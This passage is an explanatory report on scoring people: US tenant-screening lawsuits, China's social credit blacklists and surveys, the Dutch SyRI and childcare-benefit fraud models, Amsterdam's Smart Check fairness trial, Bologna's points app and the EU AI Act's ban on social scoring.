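Federal regulators have mostly acted against errors. RealPage, a screening company, agreed in 2018 to pay $3 million after the FTC accused it of matching applicants with other people's criminal records. AppFolio, another screening company, settled with the FTC over claims that it had failed to check for sealed records.

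In October 2023 TransUnion and its rental screening subsidiary agreed to pay $15 million to settle a case brought by the FTC and the CFPB, including $11 million for renters and a $4 million penalty. The agencies alleged that the subsidiary had failed to ensure that its eviction records were accurate and had not told renters which companies supplied those records. Renters need to know the source because they have to correct an error there to stop it from reappearing.

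Federal support for tenants has since weakened. In 2021 the CFPB said in an opinion that matching by name alone did not meet the Fair Credit Reporting Act's standard of accuracy. It withdrew the opinion in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents, though the standard itself still applies. The Justice Department had supported the tenants in the SafeRent and CoreLogic cases, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them.

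States and cities have tried to limit what landlords see or how they use it. By 2022, California, Florida, Minnesota and Oregon had laws that sealed some public records, such as eviction filings. Since May 2025, tenants in Massachusetts have been able to ask a court to seal certain eviction cases. Nine states barred screening reports from including convictions more than seven years old. Philadelphia prohibited landlords from rejecting applicants solely because of their credit score.

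California, Maryland and Washington also passed laws allowing reusable reports, which would let Dana pay once and check the contents before applying. But those laws don't necessarily require landlords to accept them. A law that sealed eviction cases from the day of filing would help her more, because Daniel's case would never have reached the broker.

### Why lawsuits and not protests?

Tenants resist screening partly because they have few alternatives. In a survey by TransUnion, which sells screening reports, nine in ten landlords said they used some kind of report, so a rejected applicant is likely to face screening again. Louis found another home, but it cost more.

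Lack of alternatives can't be the whole explanation, because borrowers lack them too. But a borrower with a low credit score can usually learn roughly what lowered it, pay bills on time for a year and apply again. Dana can do nothing to improve a score that depends on Daniel's eviction case, and her years of paying rent on time probably don't count. Lack of alternatives seems to provoke resistance when people also have no practical way to correct or improve their score. This inference rests on comparing two regimes that also differ in other ways, such as how relevant their data seem.

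Most renters still comply with screening. In a 2022 survey, 68% said they had paid an application fee, and there is little sign of mass protest. One likely reason is that rejected applicants have no obvious common target. Hundreds of companies produce the reports, and some applicants never learn which one assessed them. Rejected applicants also need a home quickly, and the problem becomes less urgent once they have one. People with a real eviction or conviction may not want to draw attention to it, and renters who aren't moving have no immediate reason to care.

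Lawsuits avoid some of these difficulties. Louis and Douglas could sue on behalf of every rejected voucher holder in a similar position, including people who had never heard of SafeRent. They also had lawyers from established consumer and legal aid organisations, and laws that gave them a claim. Critics of the credit bureaus in the 1960s had no such laws, so they turned to journalists and Congress. Renters now have the rights that campaign won, along with the Fair Housing Act of 1968, so they can take grievances these laws cover straight to court.

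Some landlords have also gone to court, to challenge Minneapolis's limits on tenant screening. The CoreLogic ruling makes it harder for advocacy groups to sue in their own name, which may shift more of the dispute to city councils and state legislatures.

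## Why do surveys in China find support for social credit, and what has met resistance there?

American tenants can sue a screening company and sometimes force it to change, but people in China have far less room to fight a score that their government runs. A lack of lawsuits there is therefore poor evidence that people accept the score. In the best-known opinion survey, 80% of respondents approved of social credit and 1% disapproved. How well those figures reflect people's views depends on what the respondents knew about the system and whether they dared to criticise it.

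### There is no national score

China has no single score that follows every citizen, although Western headlines have often described one like that in the *Black Mirror* episode "Nosedive". Courts, ministries, cities and companies run their own blacklists and scores, and mostly do not share their data. The China Story's *Is China’s Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?* traces social credit back about 25 years, to officials and businesses who wanted to deal with counterfeit goods, unpaid debts and widespread disregard for regulations. Most of the system still concerns whether companies obey the law.

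The blacklists, the harshest part of the system, involve no score. The Supreme People's Court lists about nine million people who have refused to obey a court order. Regulators keep other lists for offences such as fraud, dumping pollutants or making substandard medicine, and add the names by hand. At least ten million citizens are on a blacklist of some kind, so most of them are there for defying a court order. Some cannot fly, and others may lose subsidies, professional qualifications or loans. The penalties can be far out of proportion to the offence. Some companies were put on the court's list over an unpaid fine of 500 yuan (about $70), and their executives could no longer fly or leave the country.

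The commercial scores are milder. Ant Financial, a subsidiary of the online retailer Alibaba, launched Sesame Credit in 2015 because most Chinese people had no credit card and little borrowing history. Sesame Credit turned shopping habits and other data into a three-digit number. One executive suggested that people who bought beer might be less trustworthy than people who bought nappies. Friends' scores made up 5% of a user's own. The central bank refused Sesame Credit a credit licence in 2017, and in 2018 the company apologised after a controversy over users' privacy, according to state broadcaster CGTN's *Suzhou's controversial behavior scoring system triggers heated debate* (2020). Sesame Credit still exists, but it is voluntary and has little practical use.

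### How cities award points

The idea of a score for good citizenship comes from the city pilots, especially the one in Rongcheng, a small coastal city in Shandong province. Every adult there started with 1,000 points and a grade between AAA and D, and could gain or lose points in more than 200 ways. In *The complex reality of China's social credit system*, a South China Morning Post report, Gan describes how this worked in one village. A 52-year-old "information gatherer" walked around writing down, with pen and paper, what her neighbours had done for the community, then added up the points on an old calculator. High scorers got rice, cooking oil and cash. Villagers lost points for littering or neglecting elderly parents.

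*Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, from the Stanford research centre SCCEI, summarises a study of a larger scheme. The researchers, Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas, call the city Meritown to protect the people they interviewed. The city's 2019 rulebook had 389 rules, 124 rewarding conduct and 265 punishing it. The table gives examples from both places.

| Conduct | Points | Place |
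|---|---|---|
| Giving the village a television worth 3,000 yuan | +30 | Rongcheng |
| Having a son in the army in Tibet | +10 | Rongcheng |
| Spending eight hours installing a basketball hoop | +2 | Rongcheng |
| Helping with disease control in the pandemic | +100 | Meritown |
| Volunteering for 300 hours | +50 | Meritown |
| Abusing a family member | −50 | Meritown |
| Heading a company that goes bankrupt | −50 | Meritown |
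| Tutoring privately while teaching at a public school | −20 | Meritown |
| Not wearing a mask in the pandemic | −10 | Meritown |

Adding these up produces odd results. The villager who gave the television earned as many points as someone would for 120 hours of work on basketball hoops. A Meritown resident who abuses a relative and then volunteers for 300 hours is back at 1,000 points, the same score as a neighbour who did neither.

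Meritown's top scorers got perks such as cheaper heating, while police monitored people graded D. About a third of the punishable acts were not offences under any existing law. Another 71 acts lowered a person's grade immediately, and the largest share of these (25%) were political. Two thirds of the political offences involved petitioning the local government, which is legal. Rural residents were the target of more penalties than urban residents (28% compared with 12%) and far fewer rewards (6% compared with 48%). Residents could appeal online, but an appeal was unlikely to help someone who objected to the rules themselves.

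### What is left of the system in 2026

Chinese lawyers criticised these schemes, arguing that "credit" should mean finance or compliance with the law, not conduct such as eating on the subway, and that blacklists restricted citizens' rights without justification. The central government came to agree with much of this criticism. In 2019 the National Development and Reform Commission, its main economic planning body, ordered cities to use points only for rewards. At the end of 2020 the government limited blacklisting to severe violations and threatened to abolish pilots that did not comply. Rongcheng made its scheme voluntary and reduced the range of behaviour it covered. German journalists who visited in 2024 found that nobody cared about collecting points any more.

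Local officials had their own reasons to go slowly. For *Hobbling Big Brother*, Tsai, Wang and Lin (2021) interviewed 23 people in a coastal city the government had chosen as a model for social credit. Officials there had made more progress scoring businesses than people because they saw scoring ordinary people as the greatest political risk. In another city, an official asked the researchers, "What's the definition of credit or integrity in the social credit system?"

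In March 2025 the Communist Party and the government issued a guideline with 23 measures, China's State Council announced. Under the Chinese text, which Backer (2025) reproduces with a commentary, local governments may use ratings of individuals only as a reference for giving rewards, and the ratings may not include private details or information unrelated to credit. Any measure that takes away rights must have a basis in law or regulation. But the guideline also calls for new blacklists for the property market, the internet, the labour market and long-term energy contracts.

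Later rules have mostly dealt with money and companies. In December 2025 the central bank was offering to delete records of overdue personal debts of up to 10,000 yuan if borrowers repaid them by the end of March 2026, according to Caixin's *The Economic Logic Behind China's Credit Amnesty* (2025). Since 1 April 2026, companies have been able to apply through a national procedure to have negative records removed (CMS, *Corporate Reputation in China*). That month the government also announced a common framework for rating companies' credit, according to Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (2026). In October the financial regulator began blacklisting severe violators for three years (Caixin, *China to Blacklist Severe Financial Violators for Three Years*, 2026).

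The Chinese government published a draft national social credit law in November 2022, but the legislature had not passed it as of January 2026, according to NPC Observer's *Social Credit System Development Law*. IANS's *AI could turn China's social rating system into surveillance tool, scholar warns* (2026) reports that a Chinese legal scholar has warned that adding artificial intelligence to the system could turn it into a tool for large-scale surveillance.

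### What did people approve of in 2018?

The 80% figure comes from Genia Kostka, a professor of Chinese politics in Berlin, who surveyed 2,209 internet users aged 14 to 65 between February and April 2018. About half of all respondents approved strongly, and 19% neither approved nor disapproved.

Very few respondents were thinking of a government score. *China's social credit systems are highly popular*, a summary of the study published by the Berlin research institute MERICS, reports that more than 80% used a commercial scheme, usually Sesame Credit, while only 7% believed they were part of a local government pilot. Although 43% lived in a pilot area, only 11% of those knew it. Those who knew made up about 5% of the whole sample, so some of the 7% seem to have been wrong. Most respondents had experience of a voluntary app that waived deposits and sped up hotel check-ins. Their approval is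 little evidence of how they would feel if a neighbour deducted points for littering.

Approval was highest among older people and among the wealthy, educated and urban. Kostka, who had expected these groups to worry most about privacy, concludes in *China's social credit systems and public opinion* (2019) that they saw social credit as a source of benefits and a way to promote honesty. They were also best placed to use the benefits, since someone who never stays in hotels gains nothing from a faster check-in.

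### Support for particular punishments

Chuncheng Liu's survey for the China Data Lab at the University of California San Diego came closer to the government schemes, because Liu took all its examples of behaviour and punishment from existing or proposed ones. Between January and April 2020, 1,173 urban adults said whether they supported including particular kinds of behaviour in social credit records, and particular punishments for people with bad records.

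SCCEI's *Who Supports Social Credit Systems in China?* reports that 75% supported recording misbehaviour on trains, 71% supported recording domestic violence and 59% supported recording how people sort their rubbish. Support for recording protests or petitions was 49%. Among the punishments, 78% supported barring people with bad records from the civil service and 77% supported restricting their travel. Only 42% supported keeping the children of people with bad records out of private schools. Liu's *How Chinese Citizens See Social Credit* reports that changing jobs was the only item with an average rating below neutral.

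People were also more willing to expose offenders to strangers than to their neighbours. While 59% supported publishing offenders' details on local or national credit platforms, 47% supported publishing them in the offenders' residential community. Liu's survey overlapped with China's first pandemic lockdowns, when people may have been unusually keen on discipline in public places, so support could have been lower in a normal year.

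As in Kostka's survey, richer, better-educated and urban people were more supportive. But Communist Party members and people with relatives in government jobs were less supportive than others. Liu suggests that they face more scrutiny. Rongcheng's party members had to meet extra requirements, such as regular volunteering, and Meritown's public servants had to earn bonus points every year to stay eligible for promotion. Similarly, American and British welfare claimants were more reluctant than other people to let AI decide on benefits.

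Respondents who had used commercial scores were also less supportive of the government's surveillance and punishments. This counts against the idea that perks explain the approval, because people who had enjoyed Sesame Credit's perks should then have been more supportive. Perhaps they liked a score that gave discounts but did not want the state to have one. Liu's questions were about punishments, whereas Kostka's respondents could approve of social credit with only the rewards in mind.

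### Does approval survive more information?

Two studies tested what happens when people learn about the system's political uses. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (2022) reports an experiment that Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao ran in 2019 with 750 students at three leading universities. They randomly assigned students to read an example of social credit keeping order, such as punishing a drunk driver who had caused an accident, or an example of repression, such as punishing a citizen who had criticised the government. A third group read both, and a control group read neither.

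Average support was 7.5 out of 10, and learning about repression lowered it by 12%, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*. That drop of roughly 0.9 points left support well above the middle of the scale. The drop was larger among students who got their news only from state media. Reading about public order made no difference, presumably because students had already heard this information. Of 646 reports on social credit from the three main state media outlets, only 2.8% were at all negative, and a single sentence in one of them touched on political repression. Yet at least ten local governments had included rules for punishing petitioners or protesters in their schemes.

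The effect was much larger in *What Do Young Chinese Think About Social Credit?* by Rieger, Wang and Ohlberg (2020). They described four real pilot projects to students in China, Germany and Taiwan, listed possible benefits and dangers, and then asked again about one project, a general score for everyday behaviour that determines privileges such as booking fast trains. Of the 215 Chinese students, 53% were positive about the score before reading the list and 29% afterwards. Opinion did not change in Taiwan and became slightly more favourable in Germany, so asking twice does not fully explain the drop.

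The two results are hard to compare because one is an average and the other a share. If many students moved from mildly positive to neutral, the share could halve while the average barely changed. Opinions may also have been easier to shift when the questions were about one specific, intrusive score rather than social credit in general. Both studies used students, who may be more or less sensitive to these dangers than shopkeepers or retired farmers.

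*Media framing and public support for China's social credit system* (2025), by Xu, Krueger and colleagues, reports a later experiment with 1,600 people in China. The researchers showed some respondents the Western account of social credit, which presents it as repressive. This was associated with lower support only when respondents also read that the system monitored social behaviour, and made no difference when they read that it monitored financial behaviour. Kiviat's American respondents made a similar distinction when they accepted credit records for loans but not for car insurance. In both countries, people seem to put up with a record of unpaid debts more easily than a record of how someone lives.

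### Can people in China answer honestly?

Kostka told respondents that she would anonymise their answers, but concedes that some may still have feared reprisals. In *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* (2023), she counts people who gave neutral answers as doubters because she assumes that neutrality is a safe way to disagree. By that count, 21% of the 2018 sample were doubters, still a small minority.

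Fear does not seem to have dictated all of the answers. About half of Liu's respondents declined to support the surveillance of protesters. Rieger and colleagues found that Chinese students rated government surveillance and self-serving institutions as the biggest risks of social credit, and abuse of data by private companies as a much smaller one. State media had concentrated on the companies, so students who only wanted to give safe answers would have done the same.

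Fear is also a smaller problem for the experiments than for the overall approval figures. It should affect each randomly chosen group about equally, so it cannot easily produce a gap between them. If anything, students who have just read about a citizen punished for criticising the government have a new reason to hide disapproval, in which case the true drop in support was larger than 12%. How far fear inflates the 80% is unknown, and asking the same people again in the same way would not settle it.

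Some people may also have approved because they thought they had no privacy left to lose. In Kostka's interviews, many assumed that the security services could already see any data they wanted. Turow and colleagues found similar resignation among American shoppers, except that the Americans said they wanted control over their data.

### Germany, Britain and the United States

Few surveys have asked people in different countries the same questions about social credit. Rieger and colleagues asked German, Chinese and Taiwanese students about four projects. At most 19% of the German students approved of any one project, while between 41% and 57% of the Chinese students did, depending on the project. Taiwanese students fell in between, though their average is rough because there were only 61 of them. Taiwan shares much of China's culture but has a free press and competitive elections, so culture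 may explain part of the gap between China and Germany but probably not all of it.

The best figures for Britain and the United States concern other technologies, so they do not measure opinion on social credit. Kostka combined her 2018 survey with two others, but asked only the Chinese respondents about social credit. In a 2019 survey by Kostka and her colleagues, 9% of respondents in China opposed facial recognition, compared with 23% in Britain, 26% in the United States and 32% in Germany. Chinese respondents opposed facial recognition more often than social credit, perhaps because a camera is easier to notice than a database. The closest American evidence on social credit is Pew's 2018 question about a personal finance score, which is much narrower than Meritown's.

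### Trust in the government and distrust of other people

In all the countries Kostka studied, people who distrusted their government were more likely to be doubters. Liu likewise found more support among people who trusted the central government and the political system. Trust is a plausible explanation, since people who expect officials to use a score well have less reason to fear it. In China, however, a frightened respondent would claim both to trust the government and to like its policy, so fear may account for some of the link between the two answers.

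Distrust of other people is better evidence because people can admit to it safely. In a national survey of 2,028 internet users, Xu and colleagues found that people with less trust in others were more supportive of social credit and thought it could make society more trustworthy. Rieger and colleagues had students imagine choosing between a sure 3 euros and whatever share of 11 euros a stranger decided to give them. Chinese students were less willing than the other students to rely on the stranger, and they also felt less safe at night.

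Chinese survey respondents had practical reasons for wanting a way to tell whom to trust. Food scandals and online fraud were common, courts were weak, and many households could not get a loan because no lender had a record of them. In Kostka's survey, 72% said that a company's social credit rating influenced what they bought. American lenders in the 1960s also used scores to deal with strangers, but Chinese respondents had an added reason to approve, since they could use the ratings to check on businesses. This explains support for blacklisting a fraudulent restaurant better than it explains support for deducting points from a villager.

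Ignorance explains a good part of the approval, and the need for some check on businesses and strangers explains much of the rest. The effect of perks is less certain because the two surveys disagree about people who had used commercial scores. Kostka's survey also came before the pandemic, when people learned much more about what an official rating could do to them.

### Suzhou's civility code

From February 2020, residents of Suzhou, a city near Shanghai, had to carry a health code on their phones. Guards at shops, malls and stations scanned it. A green code let people in, a yellow one kept them out of some places, and a red one meant quarantine. Global Voices' *A Chinese city withdraws 'civility code' following online criticism* (2020) reports that the city added a "civility code" to the same app on 3 September.

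Suzhou's "civility code" gave each registered user 1,000 points, with one index for behaviour in traffic and another for volunteering, according to *Suzhou to modify its civility program* (Cang, 2020). More indexes were planned. High scorers could get discounts on public transport and film tickets. People reacted angrily online, and the city ended the trial after three days, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Suzhou introduced a new social scoring system, but it was too Orwellian*. Officials blamed "slight misunderstandings" and promised that the final version would not be mandatory, according to Sixth Tone's *Suzhou Backtracks on ‘Civility Code’ for Monitoring Residents*.

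The outcry is puzzling at first because Suzhou already had a score with more serious consequences. Residents' Osmanthus scores, named after the city's flower, rose when they gave blood or volunteered and fell when they defaulted on a loan or broke traffic rules. According to Caixin's *Social Credit Scores as an ‘Everything Bucket’* (2019), the scores could make it easier or harder to get bank loans and public services. Critics had called such scores unfair, but Suzhou kept the Osmanthus score.

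One difference is that many residents had probably never heard of their Osmanthus score, if they were like the people in Kostka's pilot areas. American credit scores also met little opposition while borrowers did not know about them. The civility code, by contrast, appeared in an app that people had to use every day. They could imagine a guard turning them away for a low civility score, even though the city had announced only perks. Sixth Tone's *City's Plan for Permanent 'Health Codes' Sparks Online Backlash* reports a similar reaction in Hangzhou in 2020, when the city proposed keeping health codes permanently and adding a score out of 100 based on medical records and habits such as smoking.

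Critics of the civility code also ran less risk than critics of national policy would have, because they were criticizing one city's trial and the central government had already told cities not to punish people through points. State media even partly took their side. China Daily, a government newspaper, wrote of people's rising fears of intrusion into their private lives.

### Red codes for bank depositors

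The health codes met little resistance at first because people could see what they were for. In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province suspended withdrawals, supposedly for system maintenance. Thornton recounts that when the suspension dragged on, customers connected it with a police investigation. In June, depositors began to protest, and the local government gave protesters red health codes.

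A red health code was supposed to mean a risk of infection, but officials used it to stop bank depositors from demanding their money. This was scope creep, and public opinion gradually turned against the health codes. Changing the formula would not have helped the depositors, because officials could set the colour themselves. Anyone with a red code also had to quarantine, which made it hard to keep protesting about the bank or to go to an office to dispute the code.

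## Why have some European governments had to give up scoring citizens?

European governments answer to independent judges, privacy regulators and parliaments, whereas bank depositors in Henan had little hope of suing the officials who turned their health codes red. All three have challenged Dutch officials who scored people for fraud. A court stopped one national system in 2020, the cabinet resigned over a scandal involving another in 2021, and Amsterdam gave up its own fraud score in 2023 after trying for years to make it fair.

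### How SyRI produced a risk report

SyRI, short for *Systeem Risico Indicatie* (system risk indication), searched linked government records for people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud or breaking labour law. Officials had already tried simpler versions. In a project that began in 2005, they compared the water use of people on social assistance in 65 municipalities with the living arrangements those people had declared. SyRI got a legal basis in January 2014.

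A SyRI search began when a city and other public bodies, such as the tax office, requested it from the social affairs minister, according to the judgment that ended the system, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020). Together, these bodies could hand over 17 categories of records, including work, tax, fines, property, housing, education, pensions, debts and benefits. A separate agency replaced names and addresses with codes and ran the combined files through a risk model. The model gave points for each warning sign, with more points for rarer signs, and excluded anyone whose total fell below a cut-off.

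The government kept the points secret, so the numbers here are made up. Suppose a man receives social assistance as a single person but a healthcare allowance as a married one, a mismatch the government gave as an example. The model gives him 40 points for that and 30 because his bank balance grew unusually fast. His total of 70 is above the cut-off of 60, so he counts as a potential hit. The agency restores his name and sends his file to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who weed out false alarms and decide whether to issue a risk report on him.

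A SyRI report meant that a person was worth investigating. Nobody could penalise them because of the report alone, but it stayed in a register for up to two years, and police and prosecutors could ask for it. Nobody had to tell the person about the report, because the law required only a notice in the Government Gazette that a project was starting. The Dutch government launched five projects from 2015, in places including Rotterdam and Haarlem, and confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in what it called problem districts.

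### What the judges objected to

Civil rights groups sued the state in 2018, and a trade union confederation joined them. They argued that SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

The judges accepted much of the government's case. They agreed that fraud undermines public support for welfare, that the state should use new technology against it, and that risk profiles are not unlawful in themselves. The state described its model as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts and did not learn on its own. But the judges could not check this, because the state had withheld the model and its warning signs from the court as well as the public. It feared that citizens would change their behavior if they knew the signs, much as Fair Isaac had feared that borrowers would game a published credit score.

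Because of the secrecy, people could not defend themselves against a risk report, and the judges could not rule out that SyRI singled out poor people or immigrants, which they considered a real risk. The analysts' check for false alarms did not reassure the judges, because the state kept that method secret too.

The court also objected to the amount of data SyRI could use. It found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data that is not eligible", and no independent body reviewed a project before it started. The government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the groups that sued. Rotterdam and several other cities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 under pressure from the lawsuit.

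The ruling is good evidence that a court may strike down a scoring regime for its opacity even when it accepts the regime's purpose. It is weaker evidence of what residents objected to, since most of the people whose records SyRI searched probably never knew. American lenders also kept their formulas secret and faced no such ruling, but Dutch judges could require the state to justify an intrusion into private life. Opacity mattered to the judges partly because it prevented people from contesting a report, so the case does not separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of being unable to contest.

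### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax office used a different score for childcare benefits. The government covers part of parents' childcare costs, from a third for high earners to 96% for some low earners. It pays in advance and later reclaims any excess.

In 2013 the tax office introduced a risk classification model, which scored applications by how likely they were to contain errors. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how one of the model's inputs, "Dutch citizenship: yes/no", raised the scores of applicants who were not Dutch. The model was also partly self-learning, so it changed without instructions from a programmer. Officials who reviewed a high-scoring application could not see what had produced the score.

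The tax office suspended a family's payments as soon as the model selected the family. An official then looked for mistakes, and a missing signature or a late payment of the parents' own share could be enough to reclaim everything. A mother on a low income who had received €12,000 a year for three years and forgot to sign a contract could owe €36,000. If the official also labelled her a fraudster, the tax office would record intent or gross negligence without checking, and she would lose the right to pay in instalments. It did this to anyone with that label who had received more than €10,000 a year or had to repay more than €3,000. A richer family that made the same mistake would owe less because it had received less.

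Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. The tax office also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, so it had a reason to pursue claims whether or not they were justified. Families fell into debt, lost their homes and broke up. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the injustice unprecedented, and the cabinet resigned the next month. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims, and 19,000 of them had received at least €30,000 in compensation.

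### Which harms came from the score?

The score determined whom officials investigated first, and its use of nationality put more foreigners under suspicion. The enormous debts came from the repayment rules. If the tax office had kept those rules but removed nationality from the model, it would still have ruined families, though a smaller share of them would have been foreign. If it had reclaimed only the money that parents were not entitled to, far fewer families would probably have lost their homes, although the biased model would still have subjected foreigners to unfair checks and suspended payments.

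Officials also discriminated independently of the model. The privacy authority fined the tax office €2.7 million because inspectors kept records of parents' second nationality and used them to decide whom to investigate, according to DutchNews.nl's *Tax office fined €2.7m for discriminating against dual national families* (2021). Four months later the authority fined the tax office another €3.7 million for a blacklist of suspected fraudsters, which had no legal basis and was often wrong, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’*. WTOP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022) reports that an internal investigation had found that the office told staff to treat people's nationality and appearance as signs of fraud risk.

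Amnesty, which campaigns against such models, calls this one "a small but important" aspect of the scandal, which seems right. The case is strong evidence of what happens when people cannot contest a decision, but weaker evidence about algorithms. American renters often lose an apartment during the 30 days a dispute can take, while these parents could not clear their names for years.

### Amsterdam tries to build a fair model

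Amsterdam knew this history when it began to develop Smart Check in 2019. Its caseworkers passed suspicious welfare applications to investigators, who could demand bank statements and visit people at home, and more than half the investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped a model would flag fewer people and make fewer mistakes. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) follows the officials and their critics, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the results.

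Smart Check scored each application on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can stand in for ethnicity. They chose a type of model that people can follow and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Applications with a risk score above 0.56 went to an investigator.

The city also consulted its Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates. After a presentation in late 2021, the council persuaded the developers to use fewer facts and to drop age. In March 2022, it still asked the city to stop the project. It wrote that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so analysing everybody's data was disproportionate. The city's data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte had approved the project, and the city went ahead.

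### Fair by one measure and unfair by another

The first tests showed how hard it is to define a fair score. The table gives Lighthouse's figures for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Other applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 35% | 53% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 14% | 18% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Chance of a flag for someone with nothing to investigate | 26% | 44% |

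By most of these measures the model treated foreigners worse, but its flags were more likely to be wrong for Dutch citizens. If two groups differ in how often their applications merit investigation, narrowing the gap on one measure widens it on another.

The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because a needless investigation does harm. The model wrongly flagged applicants who were non-Western nationals almost twice as often as Western nationals. The developers then changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases that had merited investigation, they gave Western nationals more weight and non-Western nationals less, and they did the reverse among cases that had not. The gap almost disappeared, though the model became less fair to full-time parents.

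The city had also tested its caseworkers in the same way and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. The city claimed on the government's Algorithm Register, a public website, that Smart Check treated most groups more equally and judged applications better than the staff it would replace.

In 2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens more likely than others. The model also sent more people to investigators but was not noticeably better at finding applications that merited investigation. Lighthouse attributes the extra investigations to a cut-off that was too low, which the city could easily have raised. Over half the cases in the training data merited investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. The reversal of the bias is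 harder to explain.

The city's own account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favorable, stating that the model appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false alarms. Lighthouse is the more independent source, though it relied on totals the city calculated. Both report that the city could not rule out discrimination, which was the deciding factor. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge, cancelled the project in November 2023, after it had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. Critics had been demanding cancellation since March 2022, so the pilot's results explain the timing better than the criticism does.

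### Was good procedure enough?

Amsterdam did much of what Tyler's research on procedural justice would suggest. It let people affected by the model speak, explained its reasoning and looked for bias. Participation Council members remained opposed, and one member, Anke van der Vliet, said, "We distrusted it from the start." Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because it feared another scandal. If he is right, good procedure cannot quickly restore trust that an earlier regime destroyed.

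But the procedure had a serious gap. The council could change which facts the model used, but its refusal did not stop the project, and elected city councillors heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start. People who are consulted and then overruled may not feel they had a say. The case also cannot show how applicants would have received a working model, because this one failed its test. The council was also small, and its members may have been more critical than ordinary applicants.

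Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought that no amount of testing could have saved the project. A model that treats nationalities equally may still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain districts. De Zwart also questioned whether a government may judge people's future behaviour by their past. Data scientist Loek Berkers, who worked on the model, replied that much of this applies equally to caseworkers. When the city cancelled Smart Check, it went back to a process that it had found to be biased in its own tests.

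American lenders could argue that credit scorecards were fairer than credit managers, and the scorecards also helped them lend to more people. Amsterdam, however, could not show that its Smart Check model was clearly fairer than a caseworker, and honest applicants would have gained nothing from it except perhaps a smaller chance of a needless investigation.

### Bologna's points for good citizens

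Other European cities have offered rewards instead of looking for fraud. In 2022 the Italian city of Bologna announced a pilot of the Smart Citizen Wallet, a phone app. Jungle World, a German weekly, reports that residents would earn points for sorting their rubbish, using public transport and avoiding fines. According to LabParlamento's *Cittadinanza a punti, altolà dal Garante privacy*, joining was voluntary, and people could spend the points on rewards from the city and its partners.

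The scheme still met objections. Jungle World warned that it could deepen social discrimination. A resident who needs a car to reach a night shift, for example, would earn fewer points than an office worker on a bus route. Italy's privacy authority opened an inquiry into the scheme and another into one in nearby Fidenza that gave social housing tenants points for their behaviour. In *Artificial Intelligence and Social Scoring Systems*, the authority's vice-president, Cerrina Feroni, describes social scoring as one of the most intense forms of automated governance.

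Lawyers also doubted that such schemes were lawful just because people had signed up for them. In *Cittadinanza a punti e social scoring*, Citino discusses a related Bologna project that gave people prizes for their travel data, and argues that a citizen's consent is not a sufficient legal basis. European privacy law requires consent to be free, and regulators generally doubt that people can refuse a public authority as freely as they can refuse a shop.

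Bologna's wallet was voluntary, but that did not protect it from backlash as it seems to have protected telematics insurers. One likely reason is that the wallet combined conduct from unrelated parts of life, whereas a telematics score covers only driving. Another is that a government did the scoring, which people may associate with China's social credit system. The objections came mainly from a regulator, lawyers and journalists, so we can't tell from them how many residents would have liked the rewards.

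### The European Union's ban on social scoring

The EU bans social scoring in its AI Act, a 2024 law on artificial intelligence. The ban covers AI systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. It applies to companies as well as governments, but only if the resulting score can lead to one of two kinds of bad treatment:

- *Unrelated context:* people suffer in a setting unrelated to the one where the data originated.
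- *Unjustified or disproportionate treatment:* people suffer more than their behaviour, or its seriousness, warrants.

Either condition is enough for the ban to apply. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, give examples of banned and permitted scoring. The table pairs some of them.

| Area | Prohibited | Permitted |
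|---|---|---|
| Benefit fraud | Estimating a claimant's fraud risk from a spouse's nationality or an internet connection | Using lawfully collected data that are relevant to the benefit |
| Insurance | Setting life insurance prices by unrelated spending data from a bank | Raising a car premium in proportion to dangerous driving recorded by telematics |
| Lending | Deciding on a home loan by unrelated personal characteristics | Scoring borrowers on income, expenses and debts |
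| Everyday conduct | Withdrawing benefits from residents for late library books or too little volunteering | Offering faster refunds to online shoppers who rarely return goods |

Another example of a prohibited practice, which meets both conditions, closely resembles the Dutch scandal. A tax authority uses criteria such as low income and dual nationality to sort parents into categories such as "deliberate intent/gross negligence", stops their childcare benefits and refuses them normal repayment terms.

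The conditions fit the rival explanation that people care whether data are relevant and results deserved. The rule on unrelated contexts is close to Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, and the rule on disproportionate treatment concerns what people deserve. The life insurance example suggests that the American practice of pricing car insurance by credit records could face legal trouble in Europe. Insurers would reply that credit predicts claims, but that argument did not persuade most of Kiviat's respondents, and it might not persuade a European court.

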